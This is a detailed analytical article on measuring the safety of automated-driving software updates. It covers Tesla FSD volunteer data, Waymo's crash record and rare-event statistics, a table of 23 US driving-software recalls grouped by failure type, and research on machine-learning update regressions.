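Tesla also reports that FSD has 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. These figures can't be compared directly with the volunteers' logs, because crash counts leave out the errors that drivers catch. Roth estimated about 2,700 critical disengagements for each major crash, using a Tesla figure of 5.3 million miles per major crash.

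Tesla groups its fleet data by quarter rather than by software release, and acknowledges that the data do not control for traffic, weather, lighting or the difficulty of the drive. The share of FSD miles driven off the highway also rose from 36 percent in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42 percent in October 2026, according to a critical newsletter by Motorhead (2026), *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*.

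Tesla has published few takeover figures to compare with the tracker's. It began monthly updates on miles between disengagements in September 2024 and stopped about two months later, Electrek reported. In August 2026 it reported more than 25,000 miles between driver interventions (BASENOR's *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles*). That is about 13 times the tracker's figure, so large a gap that Tesla and the tracker must be counting different kinds of takeovers.

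Tesla says FSD v15, which first reached customers on November 21, 2026, improves the critical intervention rate 25-fold, but it doesn't give a starting point. Electrek estimates that v15 would go about 50,000 miles between critical interventions, according to *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026). Starting from Tesla's own August figure would give 625,000 miles. To support even the lower number with 95 percent confidence, volunteers would have to log about 150,000 miles without a critical disengagement.

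### Which swings hold up

The improvement from v12 to v14 is well supported. City scores rose from 129 miles in v12.5 to 853 in v14.3, and the monthly share of drives with a critical disengagement fell from 3–9 percent in 2024 to about 1–2 percent from December 2025 on. The 17 drivers who used both v13 and v14 also saw a gain. The size of the improvement is less certain, because HW3 cars left the comparison after v12 and drivers may have come to trust the software more.

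The rise in minor takeovers in v14.3 is the best-documented setback. It was large, appeared among experienced testers, and matches owners' complaints, although the new logging feature may account for part of it. On the published numbers, the v14.1 spike and fall is too big to dismiss as chance, but it cannot be attributed to the software. The differences among v13 scores and the small rise in miles per critical disengagement from v14.2 to v14.3 give no good reason to think any one release was safer than another.

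## What fleet crash statistics can and cannot reveal about one software version

Tesla owners' logs record the software version but cover relatively few miles. Waymo's public crash record covers far more, 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel by June 2026, but Waymo doesn't break down the crash rates by release. This record is the strongest safety evidence in the field and clearly shows that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, but it might not reveal a release that made them more dangerous.

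### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on its Safety Impact Data Hub. It takes its own crashes from its reports to NHTSA, regardless of fault. For the human rates, it uses police records from the same counties, weighted toward the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, and it raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes. The latest update, which Waymo (2026) announced on September 24, covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

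| Outcome, through June 2026 | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | 95% range | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.002–0.03 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 0.23–0.37 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 | 0.58–0.78 | 3.77 | −82% |

The crash counts follow from Waymo's percentages and its estimates of crashes avoided. The ranges come from applying Waymo's stated method, an exact Poisson interval, to those counts.

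The difference between Waymo and human drivers depends on the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404 over the same distance. It had seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 for human drivers. Waymo had only 48 percent fewer rear-end collisions than human drivers would have had, and these make up almost half of its injury crashes.

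Waymo's researchers have published similar results in peer-reviewed journals. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes two of these papers, by Kusano and colleagues. The first found 80 percent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The second covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction at intersections.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. The cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68 percent fewer than human drivers would have had, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). They had 76 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent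 more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not make the same comparison for other companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

### Splitting the record by period or version

Waymo's main figures combine every driverless mile since the service began, across many releases. The company explains that dividing the miles into smaller portions reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference, and that researchers pool data on automatic braking systems from several manufacturers in the same way. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether the technology as a whole reduces crashes, but it doesn't help someone decide whether this month's release is as safe as last month's.

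The hub's figures are cumulative, so subtracting an older copy from a newer one gives a rough split by period. For example, Waymo's totals through September 2025 can be subtracted from its totals through December 2025 to estimate the last three months of the year.

| Period | Million miles | Injury crashes | Injury crashes per million miles | Airbag crashes | Serious crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
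| Start to September 2025 | 127.2 | 94 | 0.74 | 39 | 3 |
| October to December 2025 | 43.6 | 28 | 0.64 | 9 | 0 |
| January to June 2026 | 100.6 | 61 | 0.61 | 32 | 0 |

The last row includes all of Waymo's Atlanta miles, some of which date from 2025. The injury rate seems to be falling, but a difference this small could be due to chance. The lack of serious crashes after September 2025 could also be chance, since all three serious crashes would have fallen in the first period about 10 percent of the time if the underlying rate had never changed. Some recent cases may also be missing, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has the police report.

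Insurance research relies on the same kind of totals. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) takes its mileage from Waymo's public milestones, such as the 200 million miles the company reached in February 2026. These milestones give the fleet's total mileage but not the mileage driven on each software release.

### Two formulas for rare crashes

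Serious crashes are so rare that a release may come and go without one. Two short formulas show how much that absence means.

Suppose serious crashes occur independently at an average rate of *r* per mile. Each mile then passes without a crash with probability 1 − r, so the chance that a fleet drives *m* miles without one is (1 − r)^m. When *r* is tiny, this is almost exactly e^(−rm), where e is about 2.718 and *rm* is the expected number of crashes. If the expected number is one, the chance of seeing none is about 37 percent.

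When a fleet has driven *m* miles without a serious crash, engineers can estimate how high the true crash rate *r* could still be. They find the rate that would make such a record only 5 percent likely. Setting e^(−rm), the probability of no serious crashes, equal to 0.05 gives *rm* ≈ 3, so with 95 percent confidence the rate is below about 3/*m*. After 100 million miles without a serious crash, for example, it is probably below three per 100 million miles.

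*Certified Control* (2021), a paper on safety checks for automated cars, cites the well-known estimate that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its fatality rate is below the human rate of roughly one per 100 million miles. Waymo has now driven nearly that far, but it says it still has too few miles to report deaths separately. *Certified Control* also argues that any change to the code invalidates the evidence from earlier miles, though other researchers dispute this.

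A single crash in *m* miles raises the 95 percent limit from 3/m to about 4.7/m, so the fleet needs almost 60 percent more miles in total to support the same claim. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) works out this problem for fatalities and notes that the more miles a fleet has driven without a fatality, the more additional miles it needs to restore the earlier level of confidence after one.

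### What the school bus release could have shown

The release behind Waymo's school bus recall was in wide use from mid-September 2025 until the company replaced it between November 5 and 17.

Miles driven on that release have to be estimated from Waymo's totals. The fleet had driven 96 million miles by June 2025, according to EVMagz, and 127 million by September, a figure CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) confirms. The fleet therefore averaged about 2.4 million miles a week over the summer, and the pace rose to 3.3 million a week in the last quarter. Allowing for the gradual rollout of the fix, the affected software drove roughly 25 million miles.

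Before October, Waymo's rate of serious crashes was about 0.024 per million miles. If the new release had been as safe as the old ones, Waymo would have expected 0.6 serious crashes in those 25 million miles, with a 55 percent chance of none. If the release had doubled the rate, Waymo would have expected 1.2, with a 30 percent chance of none. Having no serious crashes would therefore have been less than twice as likely with an equally safe release as with one that was twice as dangerous.

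By the second formula, a release with no serious crashes in 25 million miles probably has a serious crash rate below 0.12 per million miles. That is about half the human rate, which would support the claim that the release was safer than human drivers. But 0.12 is also five times the rate on earlier releases, so the release could still be a large regression.

Less severe crashes are more useful because they are more common. At the earlier rate, Waymo would have expected about 18 injury crashes on the affected software, and 28 or more would have been a clear warning. A release that doubled the injury rate would have reached that level about 94 percent of the time, but one that raised it by 30 percent would have reached it only about a quarter of the time.

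The next table shows how far the fleet must drive for an 80 percent chance of detecting that a release has doubled a given rate. It assumes that the fleet drives three million miles a week and that the old rate is known exactly.

| Outcome | Old rate per million miles | Miles needed | Time at three million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.024 | 480 million | about three years |
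| Airbag deployed | 0.31 | 37 million | 12 weeks |
| Any reported injury | 0.74 | 15 million | 5 weeks |

A fleet that updates its software every few weeks would rarely run one release long enough to pass even the easiest of these tests. The public would find out even later. Waymo published its figures through September 2025 in December, a month after the last car had received the fix.

Minor collisions are the most common and could show a change sooner, but a new reporting rule disrupted the data two months before the faulty release. From June 16, 2025, NHTSA no longer required a report of every minor collision. Waymo (2025) then stopped comparing its minor crashes with those of human drivers, because no human data follow the same rule. Outsiders could still compare two releases that both came after the change, but they don't know the mileage of each.

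### A good average and one bad behavior

For about half of the last three months of 2025, Waymo was still running the faulty release or replacing it, yet its injury crash rate was slightly lower than before. These facts are compatible, because passing a school bus is dangerous but rarely ends in a collision.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the fleet illegally passed 50 buses and that one pass in 1,000 would injure a child. The fault would then add 0.05 expected injury crashes to the about 18 expected without it, an increase too small to detect in the total. Even if each pass were 20 times as likely to injure a child, the fault would add only one expected crash.

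Pooling the releases further dilutes the effect of a bad one. If a single release had doubled the injury rate over 25 million miles, Waymo's overall reduction through June 2026 would have been 80 percent instead of 82, and readers of the hub would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

When Waymo announced the school bus recall, its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said its vehicles had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better", Axios reported. Waymo writes that it tests each candidate release against acceptance criteria before deployment and uses the crash record afterwards to check this process, so it doesn't treat the average as proof that each release is safe. More than 270 million miles with few injuries is good evidence that the process has seldom let through a release that injured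 many people. It is much weaker evidence that the process catches faults that seldom injure anyone, and the process did not catch the school bus fault.

In its report on 170 million miles, Waymo estimated that its fleet was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. The company also cites a RAND Corporation study which found that deploying automated cars while they are only slightly better than people can prevent more harm than waiting. This is a good reason to keep robotaxis running while engineers fix a fault. But the alternative to an update is usually the previous release, not a human driver. Waymo should not ship a release that doubles its injury crash rate, even though that release would still have 64 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

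*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance can cause serious harm without touching anything, and the incident would not appear on the hub. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The human crash rates on the hub also exclude freeways, so the hub's comparison with human drivers could not have covered the freeway driving that led to two recalls in 2026.

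IIHS accepts that Waymo's cars have been safer so far, but its president, David Harkey, said the federal reporting system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". The institute's researchers ran into this problem in their own study, where they had to remove hundreds of duplicate records and judge case by case which crashes were comparable. They published the results in July 2026, a year and a half after the last crash in the data.

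*Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the mileage problem by comparing the share of each crash type instead of its rate, so it can cover every company that reports to NHTSA. If a release made rear-end collisions more common, their share would rise, and this would be visible without mileage data. But this method also depends on crashes, and the school bus fault caused none.

### Signals that respond faster

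Traffic violations exposed the school bus fault much sooner than crashes could have. Waymo linked 13 illegal passes to the fault in roughly 25 million miles, about 20 times the number of serious crashes expected over that distance. The first happened about a week after the broad rollout. Even a few violations can be convincing evidence of a regression if they were very rare before. If the old release illegally passed a school bus an average of once every 20 million miles, the chance of three or more passes in two weeks and six million miles of driving would be only about 0.4 percent.

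Citations are an uneven sample of traffic violations because a police officer or a camera has to catch each one. A rise may mean only that a city has started enforcing the law more strictly or that the company has entered a new city. The fleet's own logs are better because they cover every car, but engineers have to know which behavior to search for.

Hard braking is far more frequent than crashes. Waymo's hub contains no figures for it, but suppose that a car brakes hard once every 1,000 miles. A fleet driving three million miles a week would brake hard 3,000 times, and engineers would probably notice even a 5 percent rise within about a week. But a change in the rate is hard to interpret, because hard braking may become less frequent whether a release detects pedestrians earlier or fails to detect them. A count of hard braking would probably not have revealed the school bus fault, because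 the cars slowed or stopped properly and then drove on.

Remote assistance requests are just as ambiguous. An increase can mean that ordinary scenes confuse the new software, or that engineers have set it to request help more readily, which may make it safer. A decrease can mean that the software judges scenes better or that it fails to request help when it should. The number of requests also doesn't show whether the answers were correct, and in January 2026 a wrong answer sent a car past an Austin school bus.

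These signals work best when engineers count failures per encounter instead of per mile. Suppose the fleet meets 2,000 loading school buses a week, and cars wrongly pass one in 1,000 on the old release but one in 100 on the new one. If the company first sends the new release to a tenth of its cars, they will meet about 200 buses in the first week. On average, they would wrongly pass 0.2 of them at the old rate and two at the new rate. If the new release were no worse than the old one, two or more wrong passes would happen less than 2 percent of the time, so a company that saw two could stop the rollout with nine tenths of its cars still on the old software. The same test would find nothing in July, when schools are closed.

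## Failures that recur across companies' recalls

Recall filings usually describe an individual fault, which fleet crash totals rarely reveal. Between October 2021 and November 2026, six companies recalled their driving software in the United States 23 times. Waymo and Tesla issued 12 of these recalls, and Cruise's pullover recall was another. The other ten came from Pony.ai, Cruise, Zoox and Avride, and some involved failures much like those at the larger companies.

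### Pony.ai's rounding error

The first recall of an automated driving system covered three test cars. According to AI Business' *Pony.ai recalls autonomous driving software*, a Pony.ai car with no safety operator aboard turned right in Fremont, California, on October 28, 2021, and hit a lane divider and a street sign. Its driving software had shut down less than two and a half seconds before the crash.

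Pony.ai's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022) traces the shutdown to a diagnostic check on the car's location. Computers store most decimal numbers approximately, so two calculations of the same position can differ in the last digits. On most computers, for example, 0.1 plus 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004. The check treated such a tiny difference as a location mismatch and switched the ADS off, and the car's momentum carried it into the sign. At 25 mph, a car covers about 90 feet in two and a half seconds.

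Pony.ai corrected the check that evening and updated every affected car the next day. It did not report changing how a moving car responds to a failed check, so a false alarm from a different check might have had the same result.

The California DMV suspended Pony.ai's driverless testing permit after the crash. In February 2022, NHTSA told Pony.ai it believed the software had a safety defect, and the company filed the recall a week later. The company stressed that its software and test cars had never left California, perhaps so it could still argue that federal recall law did not apply. NHTSA's deputy administrator, Steven Cliff, said road users need the same protection whether a person or an automated system is driving (Hope, 2022, *Pony.ai Recalls Three Vehicles With Autonomous Driving software*).

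### Cruise's left turn, bus and braking recalls

On June 3, 2022, a driverless Cruise car was making an unprotected left turn (one without a green arrow). An oncoming car was approaching at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. Cruise's software predicted that the other car would turn right into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard in the intersection. The other car went straight and hit the Cruise car's right rear side.

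The police found the other driver most at fault, and Cruise argued that its software had chosen the less dangerous of two options. NHTSA still suggested that a recall filing was the right way to inform the public. Cruise had already switched off unprotected left turns and reduced the area where its cars drove. It brought the turns back gradually after a new release on July 6.

In this filing, Cruise gave a failure rate, which recall reports almost never contain. It counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns. With only one event, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 22,000 turns to one in 4.9 million. The count also covers all driverless left turns before the July update, while the recall covers only the May 13 release, which was three weeks old at the time of the crash. If that release introduced the fault, the relevant number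 of turns was probably much smaller.

The next recall, for 300 vehicles, followed a collision with an articulated bus, which bends in the middle. On March 23, 2023, a driverless Cruise car was behind the bus as it pulled out from a stop in San Francisco. The car's software detected both halves of the bus before the rear half blocked its view of the front. The software kept predicting that the front half was moving forward and that the rear half would follow, even though the rear half was slowing down. The car braked too late to avoid hitting the bus.

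Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) attributes a collision with a bus to code released on January 12, 70 days earlier. Cruise updated all its cars two days after the collision. It did not describe how the previous release would have handled the same bus, but the release date makes this one of the clearest regressions among the recalls.

Cruise's last recall, in August 2024, covered needless hard braking when another vehicle or a cyclist was close behind. NHTSA had opened an investigation in December 2022 after three rear-end collisions. A safety driver was at the wheel in all three but did not prevent them. Needless braking is harder for a person to correct than a failure to brake, because there is very little time to cancel it.

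Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) lists several causes of its cars' unexpected braking. The software could mispredict the path of the road user behind, lose sensor precision because that road user was so close, or react wrongly to a supposed danger ahead. Cruise presented data to NHTSA showing that its cars braked unexpectedly less often than human drivers did, and that updates had reduced the problem further. NHTSA still requested a recall in July 2024 to close its investigation. Cruise recalled all 1,194 cars in its US fleet, although it had already replaced the software.

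### Zoox's five recalls

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, filed five recalls in 16 months. The first, in March 2025, also concerned needless hard braking. The cars could brake hard when a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk just after the Zoox car's light turned green (Claims Journal, *Amazon's Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue*, 2025), or when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind (NHTSA, recall letter, 2025).

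NHTSA concluded that Zoox cars had contributed to four collisions with unprotected road users, and that three of the collisions caused injuries. One of the four did not meet the threshold for a federal crash report, so it would not have appeared in those reports. Zoox had finished updating its 258 affected vehicles four months before it filed the recall.

Zoox's second recall involved overconfident predictions about another vehicle's movement. On April 8, 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a car that edges out of a driveway toward the robotaxi's lane and then stops. A robotaxi traveling faster than 40 mph could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would keep going.

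Overconfident predictions can lead the planner to choose an unsafe path. Suppose the software gives a creeping car a 60 percent chance of pulling out and a 40 percent chance of stopping. The planner then has a good reason to slow down, which is safe in both cases. If the software instead gives pulling out a 99 percent chance, the planner may commit to a path that is safe only if the car pulls out. If the car then stops, the robotaxi has to correct its path late. Zoox did not explain the 40 mph threshold, but a slower robotaxi has more time to make that correction.

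Zoox paused all driverless driving after the crash and resumed it on slower routes two days later, once simulation had confirmed the threshold. New software was in every car by April 17.

Three weeks later, an e-scooter rider hit a stopped robotaxi in San Francisco and fell right next to it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) attributes the movement to software that could lose track of a person lying close to the car when it was stationary or barely moving. Zoox wrote that a separate system detects impacts and alerts remote staff, but did not say whether that system had registered the scooter's impact. Zoox kept its driverless cars off the road for 13 days until the new software was ready.

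The fourth recall followed an incident on August 26, 2025, when a Zoox robotaxi making a wide right turn crossed partly into the opposite lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. By December 5, Zoox had found 62 needless lane crossings at or near intersections, about four a week, with no collisions. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) lists several causes, including mislabeled double-parked vehicles, unexpected route changes and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. An update in November addressed only some of the events, so Zoox installed a second in December.

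In June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke at a fire scene with no cones around it. It braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Firefighters and other responders put cones across two of the three lanes afterwards. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the software could already detect heavy smoke to some extent, and the July 15 update improved that detection. The company knew of no other such event.

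### Avride's lane changes

In August 2026, Avride, another developer of automated cars, recalled software in 223 vehicles because a car could merge or swerve into the next lane without yielding to a vehicle there. Avride always has a human operator on board when its cars drive on public roads, but the car could do this with so little warning that the operator might not be able to prevent a collision.

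NHTSA opened an investigation in May, citing 21 incidents that Avride had reported between December 2025 and April 2026. While preparing its answers to NHTSA, Avride concluded that three updates released between January and March had already solved the problem. The last update reached the whole fleet on April 27. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) describes the cause as "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence", which resembles Zoox's wording about the driveway crash. Avride was also adding a collision warning for operators in case the behavior returned.

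### All 23 recalls

The table covers US recalls of software that drives the car or monitors the driver, so it leaves out Tesla's rearview camera recall of May 2026. It may also be missing a recall by a smaller operator.

| Date | Company | Vehicles | What failed | Origin | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2021 | Tesla | 11,728 | False warnings and braking | Regression | False alarm |
| Jan 2022 | Tesla | 53,822 | Rolling through stop signs | By design | Other |
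| Mar 2022 | Pony.ai | 3 | Shutdown while moving | Unclear | False alarm |
| Aug 2022 | Cruise | 80 | Hard stop in a left turn | Unclear | Prediction |
| Feb 2023 | Tesla | 362,758 | Four traffic-law faults | Unclear | Other |
| Apr 2023 | Cruise | 300 | Hit an articulated bus | Regression | Prediction |
| Nov 2023 | Cruise | 950 | Pulled over with a person underneath | Latent? | Person close to the car |
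| Dec 2023 | Tesla | 2,031,220 | Weak check on driver attention | Latent | Other |
| Feb 2024 | Waymo | 444 | Hit a towed pickup | Latent? | Prediction |
| Jun 2024 | Waymo | 672 | Hit a utility pole | Latent? | Fixed object |
| Aug 2024 | Cruise | 1,194 | Needless hard braking | Latent | False alarm |
| Mar 2025 | Zoox | 258 | Needless hard braking | Latent? | False alarm |
| May 2025 | Zoox | 270 | Collision with a car at a driveway | Unclear | Prediction |
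| May 2025 | Waymo | 1,212 | Hit gates and chains | Latent | Fixed object |
| May 2025 | Zoox | 270 | Moved off beside a fallen rider | Latent? | Person close to the car |
| Dec 2025 | Waymo | 3,067 | Passed stopped school buses | Regression | Clearing the way |
| Dec 2025 | Zoox | 332 | Crossed lane lines at intersections | Unclear | Clearing the way |
| Apr 2026 | Waymo | 3,791 | Drove into floodwater | Latent? | Water and smoke |
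| Jun 2026 | Waymo | 3,871 | Entered freeway work zones | New domain | Closures and officers |
| Jul 2026 | Zoox | 105 | Drove into smoke at a fire | Unclear | Water and smoke |
| Aug 2026 | Avride | 223 | Unsafe moves into the next lane | Unclear | Other |
| Nov 2026 | Waymo | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Incomplete fix | Closures and officers |
| Nov 2026 | Waymo | 4,488 | Did not keep waiting for an officer | Latent? | Closures and officers |

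The origin and class labels are the author's judgments, based on the filings, NHTSA documents and press accounts. No one else has checked them, and the companies might dispute some.

A recall counts as a regression only if the company tied the fault to a particular release. It counts as latent if the same failure continued through many releases. A question mark means that nothing points to a recent change, but the evidence covers too few events or too short a period to be sure. One recall fits none of the four origins because Tesla intended its cars to roll through stop signs.

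The software dates in recall filings may not show when a fault was introduced. Pony.ai's recall starts with a release from July 2021. The faulty check may have been introduced then, or the date may roughly mark when the company began testing without safety operators, which it had been doing for several months by the time of the crash. Zoox's two recalls of May 2025 both cover software from August 1, 2024, although the faults were unrelated, so that date probably does not mark the start of either fault.

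Some recalls fit more than one class. Waymo's school bus fault began with a wrong prediction, and Cruise's pullover was also an attempt to clear the way. Zoox's smoke recall could also be grouped with the closures, because the car drove into an emergency scene.

### Why similar failures keep appearing

The four recalls over wrong predictions came from Cruise, Waymo and Zoox. In each case, another vehicle moved in an unusual way and the software mispredicted its movement. Two of the cases involved linked vehicles, an articulated bus and a pickup under tow. Cruise's bus recall was public eight months before two Waymo cars hit the pickup. Replaying the bus crash would not have revealed Waymo's fault, because Cruise's software misjudged the bus's hidden front half, while Waymo's mispredicted the pickup's movement because of its odd angle. A broader set of tests with trailers, tow trucks and long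 buses might have revealed it.

In the bus crash, Cruise's software kept tracking the front of the bus after it disappeared from view but wrongly treated it as still moving. Waymo's recall over hand signals seems to have involved the opposite mistake, which can also cause a crash. Its software apparently dropped an officer's instruction too soon.

False alarms led to recalls at Tesla, Pony.ai, Cruise and Zoox, more companies than any other class of failure did. Only Pony.ai's recall was caused by a false self-diagnosis, and one case is too few for a separate class. False alarms can do harm when the car's response is dangerous. Pony.ai's car switched itself off while moving, and Zoox's cars braked in front of motorcyclists. But in Cruise's pedestrian crash, the car's mistaken diagnosis of a mechanical fault helped, because the car responded by stopping.

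Reducing false alarms can also make a system miss more real dangers. This tradeoff was behind NHTSA's questions to Tesla about fog warnings. Cruise's recall report does not include any test of whether its updated cars still braked as promptly for real hazards.

In Waymo's school bus recall and Zoox's lane-line recall, cars tried to clear the way when they should have stayed where they were. The Cruise car that pulled over was also trying to clear the way. Companies probably get more feedback about blocked streets than about cars that move when they shouldn't, so engineers who respond to complaints could make the software too likely to move the car.

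The two recalls over people close to the car are the most worrying, because the second came 18 months after the widely publicized first. Cruise's software misjudged where a woman lay, and Zoox's could lose track of a person beside a stationary car. Zoox's robotaxi started to move even though the company already had impact detection and remote review, the kind of safeguards Cruise's crash suggested were needed. A simple rule that the car stays stopped after any impact until a person has checked would cover both cases.

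Only Waymo has recalled software over closed lanes or an officer's signals, but other companies' vehicles probably have the same problem. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the top US auto safety official said there was a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Many of those incidents have evidently not led to recalls.

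In both Waymo's flood recall and Zoox's smoke recall, the system had some ability to detect the hazard but did not keep the car out of it. Both companies first responded by restricting where their cars drove. Zoox released new software 25 days after the fire, while Waymo had shown no public sign of a final flood remedy by November.

Only Waymo issued recalls over fixed objects, after its cars hit a pole, gates and chains. It mentioned a low damage score only for the pole, so the filings don't support a wider class of objects that software wrongly rates as harmless. Avride's lane changes and three of Tesla's recalls don't fit any of the classes.

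### How many were regressions

Three of the 23 recalls were clearly regressions: Tesla's false braking, Cruise's bus collision and Waymo's school bus fault. Tesla's came to light within a day, Waymo's after 33 days and Cruise's after 70. The total could be as high as 17 if every recall marked "unclear" or "latent?" was also a regression.

Restoring the previous release fixes a regression but does little for a fault that was already there. Among the firmly labeled cases, a rollback would have worked in three but not in the three that were clearly latent. Undoing the June update would not have kept Waymo's cars out of closed freeway lanes in November.

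The same kinds of failure recurred after Waymo's recall remedies for school buses, floods and freeway work zones, and after Tesla's for traffic-law faults and inattentive drivers. The flood remedy was only interim, and the evidence that Tesla's traffic-law faults recurred is limited to cars using the wrong lane. These two companies' cars drive the most, which gave their fixes the most chances to fail in public. Zoox's smoke update covers 105 robotaxis, so the lack of a second smoke incident is weak evidence that it works.

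Five of the seven named classes include recalls from more than one company, and those five account for 14 recalls. This overlap supports testing every system on failures that competitors have reported. It doesn't show how likely a given company is to have the same fault, because companies that looked for the fault and didn't find it have no reason to file a recall.

### What a rising number of recalls can mean

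The companies filed one recall in the last three months of 2021, then three in 2022, four in 2023, three in 2024, six in 2025 and six by the end of November 2026. The increase could reflect worse software, more driving or a greater willingness to file.

More driving would be enough to explain the increase in Waymo's recalls. Waymo filed four in its first 171 million driverless miles, up to the end of 2025, and two in the next 101 million, up to June 2026. That is about one per 43 million miles in the first period and one per 50 million in the second. With so few recalls, however, the underlying rate could have risen or fallen considerably without changing these figures much. Recall counts are also a poor measure of safety because recalls vary so much in size. One of Waymo's covers a single collision with a pole, and another covers 16 with gates and chains.

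The companies differ in how soon they file, too. Zoox filed a recall two weeks after a robotaxi moved beside a fallen rider without touching them. Waymo filed its gates recall more than four months after the last car had received the fix. If two companies had identical software, the one that filed more readily would appear to have the worse record. Regulators also affect the count. In at least ten of the 23 cases, NHTSA had opened an investigation or pressed for a filing before the company decided on a recall.

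The recalls are harder to compare because only Cruise provided failure rates, one for its left turns and an estimate with a wide range for its pullovers. Zoox reported 62 needless lane crossings over 101 days but not how many intersections its cars had driven through. If it published the intersection count for the months before and after the December update, outsiders could check whether the fix worked.

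## Experiments on how updates break behavior that used to work

Only three of the 23 recalls could be clearly identified as regressions, partly because nobody outside the companies could test the old and new software in the same situation. Researchers can do this with image classifiers, driving planners and open-source driving software. In their experiments, updates often broke cases that the earlier version handled, sometimes while average performance improved.

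### New failures behind a better average

Machine-learning researchers call it a negative flip when a new model gets a case wrong that the old model got right. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) measured negative flips in image classifiers by comparing two copies of one network that differed only in the random values used to start training. Each copy labeled 78.3 percent of the test images correctly, but the two differed on 10.4 percent of the images. Replacing one copy with the other would introduce errors on about 5 percent of the images and correct errors on about as many others.

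An updated network can fail on images the old one got right because training adjusts millions of weights to reduce the average error, and many different settings give nearly the same average. Training doesn't reward the new network for being right on the same images as the old one. Even when the far more accurate ResNet-152 replaced AlexNet, an early image network, 3 percent of the images went from right to wrong.

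Suppose engineers run two versions of a driving system through the same 10,000 scenarios. The old version fails 300 and the new one fails 200, including 100 that the old version passed.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 9,600 | 100 |
| Old version fails | 200 | 100 |

The update fixed 200 scenarios and broke 100, which lowered the failure rate from 3 to 2 percent. The 100 broken scenarios are about 1 percent of the 9,700 that the old version had solved, but half of the new version's failures. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022), a study of language software, calls this share of failures the "negative flip impact". An update that fixed 100 scenarios and broke none would have the same totals, so engineers have to compare the versions case by case.

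The update could even make the fleet less safe. If cars encounter each broken scenario three times as often as each fixed one, the update would cause 300 failures on the road for every 200 it prevents.

Engineers can reduce negative flips by training the new model to copy the old one's answers, especially those that were right. Yan and colleagues used this method to cut negative flips from 6.4 to 2.4 percent of images, with almost no change in total errors. Averaging many networks cut them to 1.7 percent but required about 16 times as many parameters, a heavy load for a car's computer. Other methods keep the old model running and choose between the two models' answers case by case, according to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026).

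Flips also affect cases the old model was confident about, and they are most likely when the new model has to learn extra categories, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). For example, teaching a car to recognize smoke could make it miss some gray trucks it used to recognize easily.

### Updating a driving planner

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, tested what happens when engineers keep training a planner after deployment. They trained two learned planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, on seven groups of real driving logs, one group after another, as if the logs were arriving from a fleet. Using four training methods, two random seeds and a reversed order of groups, they produced 24 updated planners. Each drove the same 56 simulated scenarios as the version it replaced. To pass, a car had to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the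 road, travel in the right direction and make some progress within 20 seconds.

None of the 24 updates measurably improved on the starting version. The original PlanTF passed only 32 of the 56 scenarios, so it had plenty of room to improve. Its 12 updates together fixed 56 failures and broke 146 passes. On average, each update broke 38 percent of the scenarios the original had passed.

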